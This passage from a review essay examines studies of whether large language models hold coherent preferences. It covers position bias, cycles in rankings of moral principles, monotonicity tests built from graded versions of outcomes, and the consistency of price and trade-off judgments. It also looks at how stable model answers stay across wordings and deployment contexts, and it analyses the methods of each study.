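Dividing the position bonus by the effect of expected return shows roughly how much return the bonus is worth. For Llama 3.1 8B, coming first was worth about 4.5 percentage points of annual return. When Buchanan and Foster asked this model to explain its reasoning before it chose, that rose to about 14 points. The bonus also grew relative to the effect of return in the three other models they tested this way, although in one of them it switched to the second position. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models which always reason before answering have weaker position biases. The two results may differ because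 asking a small model to explain itself isn't the same as training a model to reason.

### Seven moral principles, without averaging

If pooling creates the appearance of coherence, unpooled choices should look much less coherent. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with moral judgments in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They used seven principles: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, physical care and emotional care. They asked models which of two situations, each violating a different principle, is morally worse. One situation is a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, which violates physical care. Another is a professor giving a student a bad grade out of dislike, which violates fairness.

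The situations come in six blocks, ordered from most to least severe according to human raters. Each block has one situation for each of the seven principles, which makes 21 pairs, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders. Five models, six blocks and two orders give 60 choice sets of 21 comparisons each. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning turned off.

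The models had to answer "1" or "2". The researchers read the probabilities that each model gave to these two tokens at the start of its reply, instead of collecting repeated answers. This gave them a choice probability for every question without sampling error.

They compared each choice set with three models of transitive choice. Write P(x, y) for the probability of judging x worse than y.

- The **weak utility model** requires one ranking of the principles such that P(x, y) is at least 0.5 whenever x ranks above y.
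- The **high certainty model** requires the same, but with 0.9 in place of 0.5.
- The **general random utility model** allows a mixture of rankings. Each of the 5,040 possible rankings gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and P(x, y) is the total weight of the rankings that put x above y.

A choice set can fit a mixture of rankings without fitting any single ranking. Suppose P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both 0.6 and P(x, z) is 0.4. The majority choices form a cycle, but they fit a mixture that gives weight 0.4 to x > y > z and weight 0.2 each to y > z > x, z > x > y, and z > y > x. A choice set can also fit the weak utility model without fitting any mixture. If P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both 1, every ranking with positive weight must put x above y and y above z, so P(x, z) must also be 1. A value of 0.5 therefore rules out a mixture but still fits the weak utility model.

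The table shows how many of each model's 12 choice sets passed each test. The last column gives the total number of cycles that Wasson and colleagues list for the sets that failed the weak test.

| Model | One ranking, weakly | One ranking, at 90% | Mixture of rankings | Cyclic triples (of 420) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
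| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' choices have only partial and unstable transitive structure, but 36 of the 60 choice sets (60%) pass the weak test, far more than chance would produce. Majority choices among seven principles can form 2²¹ possible patterns, and only 7!, or 5,040, of them are rankings. If every majority were random, a choice set would pass about 0.24% of the time.

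The test is also strict, because a model fails if even one of the 35 triples is cyclic. GPT-5.2 failed in the second block because of one cycle among authority, emotional care and loyalty. Across all the choice sets, just under 2% of triples were cyclic, compared with 25% for random choice. *Utility Engineering* found a similarly low rate for GPT-4o, although the items and methods differ. So models can have a low rate of cycles without averaging over option orders.

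### What changes when the order is reversed

The rankings were much less stable. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking or the list of violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In 8 of the 30, it changed whether the model passed the weak test.

Some of these changes are minor. In the first block, GPT-5.2 only switched sanctity and authority, which were adjacent in its ranking. But Grok's ranking in the first block, and Llama 4's and Gemini's in the fifth, reversed except for one neighbouring pair, so 20 of the 21 comparisons in each had a different winner after the swap.

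Position bias can produce reversals like these. If researchers list the principles in a fixed order and always put the earlier one first in the question, a model that always picks the first option will appear to have a perfect ranking, and swapping the options will reverse it. Some of the 36 rankings could therefore come partly from the order of the options. An error in matching the swapped answers to the situations would also reverse a ranking, so the released data is worth checking for one. Such an error wouldn't change the counts in the table, because they would still include a reversed ranking.

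If the reversals are real, averaging hides disagreement between the two orders more than it removes cycles within each one. A model could look coherent when cycles are counted in a single order, even though it would rank the options differently in the other order.

### How pooling can create a ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 choice probabilities for every pair of principles, across all six blocks and both orders. Four of the five models (all except Llama 4) now fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, and their rankings of the other principles were similar. None passed the 90% test.

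For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from their separate choice sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artefact. They also include GPT-5.2 in this group, but its pooled ranking is the same as its ranking in the fourth block. Gemini is the most striking case, because none of its 12 choice sets fitted a mixture of rankings, but their average did.

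Averaging choice sets that fail the mixture test can produce one that passes, because opposite answers cancel and move the probabilities towards 0.5, and a set of probabilities that are all close enough to 0.5 always fits some mixture. Averaging sets that all pass can never produce one that fails, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. Passing the test after averaging is therefore weak evidence of coherence.

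Averaging can also turn consistent rankings into a cycle. Suppose that P(x, y), P(y, z) and P(x, z) are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one choice set, which gives the ranking x, y, z. In another, they are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which gives y, z, x. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle. Averaging therefore doesn't guarantee a ranking, but four models have one after averaging, which suggests that their choice sets share some underlying pattern.

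That pattern may reflect how bad the situations were rather than a ranking of moral principles. People rated the violation of physical care as more severe than the violation of loyalty in every block. A model that judged only how bad each situation was would therefore tend to put physical care above loyalty on average, even if it gave no weight to the principles themselves. It could also have good reasons to rank the principles differently in different blocks, since each block describes different situations.

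### One noisy ranking or several?

Only 13 of the 60 choice sets fitted a mixture of rankings. This is weak evidence that models don't switch between several consistent sets of values, because the mixture test is very sensitive and can reject choices that most people would call coherent. In the third block, Llama 4 followed one ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair and still failed. This can happen if a model judges x worse than y and y worse than z with near certainty, but x worse than z only 95% of the time.

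In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found more support for mixtures. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, victims in self-driving car dilemmas, populations of US cities and half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each task. A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted the models' choices on held-out pairs better than a single ranking did, especially for the car dilemmas and the half-lives. This doesn't contradict Wasson and colleagues, because a mixture can predict choices better than one ranking does without fitting them exactly.

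To check whether the inconsistencies came from pooling different questions, Chawla and colleagues also repeated their analysis with the wording and option order held fixed. They still found significant violations for every model and task. The condition they tested is stricter than the absence of cycles. If a model usually picks x over y and y over z, it must pick x over z at least as reliably as the more reliable of those two choices.

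*Utility Engineering* uses a version of Thurstone's model that can break this condition while keeping a single ranking, because it lets some outcomes vary more than others. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 8, 0.1 and 0.1. A language model that fits this description would pick B over C 99% of the time, but A over C only 76% of the time. Some of the violations could therefore come from unequal variances. Others are cycles. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

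Mixtures of rankings also appeared in answers to factual questions, so they don't necessarily reflect a mixture of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its inferred rankings and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular items, which could also explain some of the mixtures in moral comparisons.

### What this means for the trend with scale

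Wasson and colleagues' results can't show whether coherence rises with scale. They tested one model from each of five developers, so they couldn't compare larger and smaller versions of the same model, and they tested only moral trade-offs. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, but this could be due to its training as much as its size.

The artefact Wasson and colleagues describe also applies only partly to *Utility Engineering*, because Mazeika and colleagues pool the two orders of the same question, whereas Wasson and colleagues also pool different situations. Averaging can't fully explain the trend, since Wang and colleagues counted cycles without pooling the two orders and still found fewer of them in more capable models on Quora-style questions. A more direct test would fit utilities to each order separately, for several sizes of the same model, and check whether the two rankings become more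 alike as the model grows.

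## Do preferences stay coherent when an option is made slightly better or worse?

A model might rank a fixed list of outcomes consistently but still respond incoherently when one of them changes slightly. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests for this with better and worse versions of outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues published in 2025.

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer a better version of A to B. For example, if it would rather someone had ten minutes of ordinary happiness than receive a free kayak itself, it should also choose ten minutes of intense happiness for that person over the kayak. If it picks the kayak instead, and it prefers intense happiness to ordinary happiness, its preferences form a cycle.

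Making an option slightly better or worse is a way to test transitivity in which one of the three comparisons is meant to be obvious. Ajayi and colleagues argue that people can trust a model only if its values carry over to new cases. The held-out pairs in *Utility Engineering* didn't test whether values carry over, because they contained only outcomes whose utilities the researchers had already estimated.

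### Seven versions of each outcome

The test requires outcomes with a property that can be stronger or weaker, so the researchers left out jobs, films, plain sums of money and laws that either pass or don't. For each of the 146 outcomes they kept, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, making a seven-step ladder with the original at step 4. MINT, the lab behind the study, shows one full ladder on its summary page, *Incoherent Values?*. At step 1, a human feels a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes. At step 4 the human is happy, and at step 7 the happiness is more intense than any they have felt before.

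Human reviewers picked out 35 ladders for revision, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked all 146 in three ways:

- It chose between every two steps of a ladder, in both orders. The researchers kept the 123 ladders on which at least 95% of its choices matched the intended order.
- It ranked all seven steps from a shuffled list. It reproduced the intended order exactly for 109 ladders.
- It judged ten times whether each step up was a clean improvement in the intended property. The researchers dropped 22 ladders on which it repeatedly found problems.

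One hundred ladders survived all three checks. The last check was lenient, because Ajayi and colleagues kept 115 of the 146 ladders despite inconclusive results, and only 9 passed outright. Some steps may therefore change more than the intended property. They also acknowledge that models may not be able to tell some neighbouring steps apart.

In the main experiment, each model compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 comparison statements, such as one alligator being saved from death. It answered each question 20 times, ten in each option order, and the researchers pooled the two orders. That makes 4,200 answers per ladder and about 420,000 per model. Plotting how often the model picked the ladder's outcome at each step gives a seven-point curve for each ladder and comparison statement, or 3,000 curves per model.

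A curve is strictly monotone if it never falls from one step to the next, so that p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇. Suppose a model picks the ladder's outcome 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 18 times out of 20 as the steps improve. The curve is 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90, which passes. If the model picks step 5 only 9 times, the curve still rises from 0.10 to 0.90 overall, but it fails because it falls from 0.50 at step 4 to 0.45 at step 5. A model's score is the share of its curves that pass.

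MINT reports a failure by GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a Chinese open-weight model, which compared each step of the happiness ladder with saving the alligator. The model picked plain happiness (step 4) less often than mild happiness (step 3), and the greatest happiness of a lifetime (step 7) less often than happiness equal to the person's best moments (step 6). The drop at step 4 may come from the wording, because step 4 is a short sentence from the original list, while Opus wrote the other six at greater length. A model may respond to the extra detail as well as to the happiness.

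### Ordered steps, disordered curves

When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. But on average only 59.5% of their curves were strictly monotone, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1%. The table gives both kinds of result for each model, with reasoning off and on where the researchers tested both. The last two columns count the ladders on which a model made no mistakes in direct comparisons.

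| Model | Monotone curves, reasoning off | Monotone curves, reasoning on | Perfect ladders (of 100), off | Perfect ladders (of 100), on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 24 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 56 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 70 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 74 | 72 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 63 | 49 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 47 | 20 |
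| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – | 34 | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – | 12 | – |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% | – | 68 |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | – | – | – |

The contrast between 97% and 59.5% exaggerates the problem, because the 97% is a share of single answers, while one dip is enough to fail a whole curve. On the fairer measure of whole ladders, models did about as badly when they compared the steps directly, ordering 817 of 1,500 ladders (54%) without any mistake.

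GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning ordered 85 of the 100 ladders perfectly, but only 58.6% of its curves were monotone. It usually ranked the versions of an option correctly but often did not keep to that ranking when it compared them with something else. Ministral 3B had almost the same share of monotone curves although it ordered only 12 ladders perfectly, so the two measures capture different abilities.

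The models generally chose an outcome more often as it got better, though not at every step. Ajayi and colleagues used 80% of the pairs on each ladder to predict choices on the rest from the step number and the comparison statement. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly picked answer favouring the ladder's outcome received a higher prediction than a randomly picked answer against it. The average was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% after the researchers shuffled the step numbers and 50% for guessing.

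The share of curves that were monotone varied by topic. With reasoning off, it was 68% for life and species, 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. With reasoning on, it was 89%, 43% and 39%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements about religion and freedom in their training text, and that general imprecision would have affected every topic equally. The evidence for this is thin, because religion has only one ladder, personal freedom has three, and life and species has four. A single badly written ladder could account for the whole religion result. General imprecision would also produce more non-monotone curves on topics where the ladder's outcomes are close in value to the comparison statements.

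### Size, reasoning or training?

The GPT-5.4 models offer the best test of size in this study because they belong to one generation from one developer. Without reasoning, the score rises from 25.3% for Nano to 54.1% for Mini, then falls to 41.3% for Standard, presumably the largest. With reasoning, Mini again scores highest, at 74.3%, compared with 58.2% for Nano and 58.6% for Standard. Nano with reasoning outscores both larger models without it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, outscores GPT-5.4 Standard in both settings. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not emerge from scale and that reasoning matters more.

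In their own data, though, the number of ladders that the GPT-5.4 models ordered perfectly rises with model size, from 24 to 56 to 70 without reasoning and from 64 to 79 to 85 with it. GPT-5.5 selected the ladders, which may favour models that resemble it, but the pattern is regular. Larger models in this family were better at recognising which version of an outcome is better, but not consistently better at applying that order in other comparisons.

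The evidence that reasoning raises scores also comes mostly from the GPT-5.4 models. Reasoning added 33, 20 and 17 percentage points to the scores of Nano, Mini and Standard, but only 4 points for Opus and 2 for Nemotron, and it lowered GLM's score by 9. With reasoning on, the researchers capped GPT-5.4 replies at 150 or 200 tokens, enough for a short paragraph, but allowed the other models up to 3,000. They excluded replies without a readable answer, so any that reached the cap before naming a letter would not have counted.

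Ajayi and colleagues suggest that Mini beats Standard because of distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger model's outputs. The smaller model might learn the larger one's typical answers and pick up fewer of its erratic ones. They have no experiment to support this conjecture. If OpenAI distilled both of the smaller models, distillation alone can't explain why, without reasoning, Nano did worse than Standard.

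The evidence for an effect of post-training is stronger. GLM-4.5 Base, the version of GLM-4.5 that has only been pretrained, scored 10.1%, compared with 79.5% for the post-trained hybrid with reasoning off. Size can't explain this gap. MINT concludes that more post-training seems to make models more coherent, and also reports strong support for the idea that a base model contains many possible characters, from which post-training selects. But the base model could be erratic simply because it hasn't been trained to answer questions as an assistant. MINT also scored it by a different method, which probably widened the gap.

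### Flat curves and tiny dips

One weakness of strict monotonicity as a measure of coherence is that a flat curve passes. A program that always answered "A" would score 100%, because its curve would be flat at 50% after pooling. But a chooser who prefers step 7 to step 1 can't consistently be indifferent between step 7 and an alligator and also between step 1 and the same alligator.

This matters most for Opus 4.6, which has the highest score and notably flat curves. Ajayi and colleagues also tested each curve for a statistically significant upward trend. With reasoning on, only 58.0% of Opus's curves had one, the lowest share of any model. Since 80.1% were monotone, at least 22% were monotone without a detectable rise. If a curve had to be monotone and rise significantly, Opus could score at most 58.0%, while GLM-4.5 Hybrid with reasoning off could still score up to 79.1%.

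Flat curves can still be coherent. If a model values an alligator's life above any ten minutes of happiness, it should choose the alligator at all seven steps. Many of Opus's flat curves probably reflect strong preferences like this. Even with the step numbers shuffled, the comparison statement alone predicted Opus's choices fairly well (an AUC of 0.76, the highest of any model), which it could not have done if Opus were splitting its answers evenly. But such curves provide little evidence about coherence, because no small improvement could have changed the choice.

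The other weakness is that a curve fails if it dips even slightly. When answers are sampled randomly, chance causes many such dips. A model with the same true probabilities as the passing example above would fail more than half the time if its curve were measured from 20 random answers at each step. Ajayi and colleagues avoided most of this noise by setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model always give its most probable token. Ten repeats of the same question should then nearly always produce the same letter, so most win rates should be close to 0, 50% or 100%.

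Temperature 0 hides some dips in the curve and magnifies others. If the probability of picking the ladder's outcome falls from 90% to 85%, the answer stays the same and the curve stays flat, but a fall from 51% to 49% changes the answer. The researchers note that models commit decisively to one option in each comparison, but at temperature 0 a nearly indifferent model will also look decisive.

For GLM-4.5 Base, the researchers read the answer probabilities directly. If they used those probabilities as the win rates, even tiny decreases would count as dips, including some that would not have appeared in the other models' results. The R² from isotonic regression suggests that this happened. Isotonic regression finds the monotone curve closest to the observed one, and R² is the share of the variation that this curve captures. The base model's average R² was 0.964, the second highest in the study,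 so its dips must have been mostly small.

Most of the base model's curves rose, since the trend test detects only upward trends and found a significant one in 87.4% of them. This conflicts with an appendix that describes the base model's trend as strong but in the wrong direction, on the grounds that R² is also high for a curve that falls steadily. The base model's choices were less predictable than the hybrid's (an AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.94), so post-training probably improves consistency, though by much less than the scores of 10.1% and 79.5% suggest.

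The ranking of the GPT-5.4 models is more robust. Without reasoning, Mini also has a higher R² than Standard (0.932 compared with 0.880) and slightly more predictable choices, so its advantage doesn't come only from tiny dips.

### Gentler tests of the same idea

Models look much more coherent under a measure that tolerates small dips. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine models in three simulated jobs and raised the stakes over five levels. In one job, a support agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, at prices from an insignificant fee to half her monthly pension. The researchers measured the net change in how often a model acted between the lowest and highest levels, then divided it by the sum of all the rises and falls along the way. A steady rise or fall scores 1. The failing curve in the earlier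 example moves a total of 0.90 and ends 0.80 higher than it began, so it would score about 0.89 before a correction for chance.

Of the 27 combinations of model and job, 22 scored at least 0.9. One exception was GPT-5.4, which recommended the upgrade less and less often up to the fourth price, then more often at the highest. These results are not directly comparable with the ladder scores, because this test had fewer levels and each point averaged 500 answers over five wordings of the scenario. Flat curves also count as steady here. Still, the results suggest that large reversals are much rarer than small ones.

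Models do best when they directly compare two options and one is better in every respect. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models, from 8 billion parameters up to proprietary ones. After correction for position bias, all twelve favoured the investment with the higher return and lower risk in every such pair. They also compared a fixed investment with one that gradually went from worse to better, much as in the ladder test. But they scored only whether the preference switched at some point, so a model could pass even if its preference for the improving investment dipped several times.

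More capable models also seem to react more sharply when an option gets worse. Across 18 models in *PriceBench* (2026), which tests language models as booking agents, a capability index correlated with sensitivity to price (0.71) and with how decisively the models chose (0.63), but not significantly with how much they would pay for better quality or a brand. Less random choices also make a model look more sensitive to price, so the two correlations may partly reflect the same thing. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that larger models' choices between hotel rooms mostly implied economically coherent valuations, while smaller models often had a strong order bias, though some larger models did not choose coherently either.

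### Do stated prices agree with stated trades?

These tests concern which option a model picks. A stricter requirement, for cardinal utility, is that its answers also agree on how much better one option is than another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prices for flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

The researchers asked their models to judge on behalf of a person whose preferences each prompt briefly described, such as a traveller who mainly wants a low fare and will accept a less convenient flight. They asked two kinds of question, one about the most the person would pay for an item and the other about how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another offer.

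A model's estimates of what two options are worth should agree with its answer about how much one option's price must change to make them equally attractive. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for flight X and $550 for flight Y, and the fares are $360 and $480. Flight X is worth $40 more to her than its fare and flight Y $70 more, so the model's answer should be that Y's fare could rise by $30 before she became indifferent. If its answer is instead that Y's fare would have to fall by $20, that implies she prefers X, which contradicts the model's own estimates.

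The calculation assumes that the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price, which can fail for someone with a tight budget. Apart from this assumption, the researchers let each item have any value. They asked 300 questions 15 times each and found the values that came closest to reproducing each model's average answers. The table shows the remaining error as a percentage of typical listed prices. It also shows in how many of the 48 comparisons the two kinds of answer differed significantly, and in how many they clearly favoured opposite offers.

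| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Significant differences | Opposite choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

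No model's answers fitted a single set of values for all three kinds of item. The errors were at most about 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but between 19% and 45% for hotels. The hotel questions covered only three kinds of room, which differed only in star rating, at prices from $100 to $1,000. This produced odd options, such as a half-star room for $1,000 a night, and the design doesn't allow a fair comparison between hotels and the other items.

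The number of significant differences is a poor guide to which model is most consistent. Qwen has the fewest, yet its hotel error is the largest. Differences are harder to detect when a model's answers vary more from one attempt to the next, so this variation can hide an inconsistency. Conversely, Opus 4.8 has the most clear reversals, at 12.5% of comparisons, although its errors are among the smallest for apartments and hotels.

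The three proprietary models made smaller errors than the three open-weight ones on apartments and hotels. This is consistent with coherence improving with capability, but a comparison of six models from different makers, with different reasoning settings, can't establish that. The open-weight GPT-OSS also did better than two of the proprietary models on flights.

Ford and colleagues also tested whether small improvements add up. They took a single change, such as a larger apartment or a shorter flight, and split it into as many as 16 smaller ones. The payments for the small changes should add up to the payment for the whole change. With two steps, the average gap between the sum and the single payment for GPT-5.5 was 5.8% of the average price of the two offers, and with 16 steps it was 11.6%. For GPT-OSS it grew from 8.3% to 36.2%. All six models had a larger gap with 16 steps than with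 two, although the test covered only four such changes. Rounding might contribute, because errors of a few dollars in each small payment can add up over 16 steps.

The models were estimating what someone else would pay, so these inconsistencies may be estimation errors rather than conflicts in the models' own preferences. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people are also known to give inconsistent prices when the framing changes.

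A preregistered experiment in *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* found a similar conflict when models answered for themselves. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, chose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, and in separate sessions named a selling price for each gamble. At the lowest reasoning settings, the choice and the prices disagreed 48.4% of the time. Random answers would disagree about as often, but these disagreements mostly went in one direction. In 38.9% of cases the model chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, and in 9.5% it did the opposite. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s.

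At the highest reasoning settings, disagreement fell for all four models, to 30.7% overall. Disagreement was low throughout when one gamble was simply better than the other, so it arises mainly when a model has to weigh a better chance of winning against a bigger prize.

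## Do a model's preferences hold when the wording or the task changes?

A model could rank outcomes consistently when asked one way but rank them differently when asked another way. Early tests of this used questionnaires written for people. In the Political Compass Test, for example, people respond to 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", with one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Their answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

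*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gave this test, which has no neutral answer, to ten models. When the prompt didn't force a choice among the four options, even the model that answered most often failed to pick one for about a quarter of the propositions, and three of the four GPT models never picked one. In nearly all of the 100 such replies that the researchers examined, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion. Most earlier studies had avoided such replies by adding an instruction to choose, as *Utility Engineering* later did.

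The researchers then tried ten wordings of the question on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, which usually chose an answer when instructed to. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Rewording could move either model's overall position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout.

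The researchers also asked for blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance. The majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and never changed the other way. Much of this shift probably comes from a habit of agreeing on multiple-choice forms or disagreeing in essays, because a real change of political views would go in both directions.

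A model's broad political lean seems more stable than its individual answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by David Rozado that models lean the same way across many political tests. But the values that models express on questionnaires often differ from those in their open-ended replies, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025).

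### Larger models and human consistency

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to compare a model's answers across rewordings, related questions on one topic, translations into four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. They also tested people on rewordings and related questions, and models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people on both. The models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones such as euthanasia.

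The inconsistency score runs from 0, when all the answers agree, to about 0.46, when a model switches completely between support and opposition. On related questions, people averaged 0.29 and Llama 3 70B 0.19. This comparison favours the model, because the researchers used its answer probabilities but recorded only one answer from each person. If a model's support falls from 60% to 40%, its score barely changes, while a person whose view shifts by the same amount may give the opposite answer and appear completely inconsistent.

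The pretrained-only version of Llama 3 scored even better, at 0.12. This seems to conflict with the ladder experiment by Ajayi and colleagues, where post-training made a model's choices more orderly. But a model that splits its probability evenly on every question would score a perfect 0, so a low score can indicate weak opinions as well as stable ones. Moore and colleagues didn't test whether consistency rises with size, because smaller models often failed to format their answers properly.

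Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, tested whether models' values correlate with one another as people's do. Someone who cares a lot about conformity, for instance, usually cares less about independence. The researchers gave six models a 57-item questionnaire on 19 values, 300 times for each of several prompts. With a plain prompt, the correlations between values looked little like those in human data. They were much closer to the human ones when the prompt assigned a character with one stated priority, such as obeying all rules and laws.

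Rozen and colleagues conclude that models can't be treated as individuals with coherent priorities. But their test relies on correlations between values, which can be calculated only if the answers vary from one run to the next, so a perfectly stable model would also fail it. The plain prompt sometimes produced incoherence, with conflicting answers to questions about the same value, but at other times it produced almost no variation. The average order of the values was more stable, and under many prompts its correlation with the human order was above 0.8.

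### Survey formats and cover letters

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether surveys can show which culture's values a model shares, using five of the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

One study tested whether models' answers to 180 questions from international opinion surveys stayed the same when only the format changed. It reversed the order of the four answers, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. Every model's answers changed significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. That threshold is fairly low, because national averages differ much less than individual people do.

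The researchers also tested choices in which the values were less obvious. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The models then rated the letters. The researchers varied whether models rated the two letters together or separately, whether they explained their reasoning before rating, how many points the scale had, and whether the prompt cast them as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Across these four changes and six dimensions, 14 of the 24 effects were statistically significant.

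Some of the largest effects came from asking for an explanation before the rating, so these results also depend on how much a model writes before it answers. A career coach could reasonably look for different things in a letter than an employer would, though Khan and colleagues call this change of role trivial. Changing the number of points on the scale is a cleaner test, and it affected five of the six dimensions, though the effects were smaller.

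Their test of extrapolability asked whether a few cultural dimensions predict the rest. They divided 65 countries among the models, had each model answer a survey as people from its assigned countries would, and grouped the countries by the results. Groupings based on one or two dimensions matched the grouping based on all six only slightly better than chance. But the same was true of real survey data, so this result doesn't show that models are less coherent than people.

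The steerability test measured how well a prompt could make a model answer like people from a particular country. With a simple instruction, the models' answers were about six times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. A prompt with optimised examples reduced this to about twice. This is evidence that the models imitate national opinion poorly, but a model could fail at that and still have stable preferences of its own.

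### How many lives for one life?

*Utility Engineering* goes beyond rankings by estimating how much of one good a model would trade for another. Mazeika and colleagues ask about different quantities of each good, such as the lives of people from a given country, and fit a curve to the resulting utilities:

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the quantity, and a and b are numbers fitted separately for each good. On this curve, each doubling of the quantity adds the same amount of utility. To find an exchange rate, the researchers look for quantities of two goods that have equal utility. If a₁ ln N₁ + b₁ = a₂ ln N₂ + b₂, then

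N₁ = exp((a₂ ln N₂ + b₂ − b₁)/a₁).

Suppose a is 1 for both US and Japanese lives, while b is 0 for US lives and 2.3 for Japanese lives. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and it takes e^2.3, or about 10, US lives to reach the same utility. Mazeika and colleagues report roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o.

The exponential makes these rates very sensitive to the values of a and b. In the example, an error of 0.7 in either value of b would double or halve the rate. If a were 0.5 for both countries, the same gap in utility would give a rate of 100 to 1. A modest difference in how often a model picks one option over another can therefore produce a large exchange rate.

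Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from different countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer in every comparison of the same countries.

They conclude that the apparent bias depends on the elicitation method. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked outright. Both results could be right if the model has a weak leaning that it expresses only when it can't choose neutrality. A completely indifferent model would show no consistent pattern even in forced choices. But someone who saw only the forced choices would wrongly expect the model to favour one country when it was free to treat them equally. In an online discussion of *Utility Engineering*, its first author said that exchange rates came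 much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering.

### The same choice in five tasks

The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* changed the wording of the question or put unrelated software work before it. In practice, a model usually makes choices as part of a task, and the task may affect what it chooses. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) calls this task the deployment context and tests its effect on more than 1.2 million choices by five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

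The five contexts were a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog (vlog) script, and a "neutral" version with only the question. For the other four, the researchers added a line before the question saying what the model was writing and a line after the options telling it to reason within that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B. The researchers repeated the experiments with one-letter answers and found the same general patterns.

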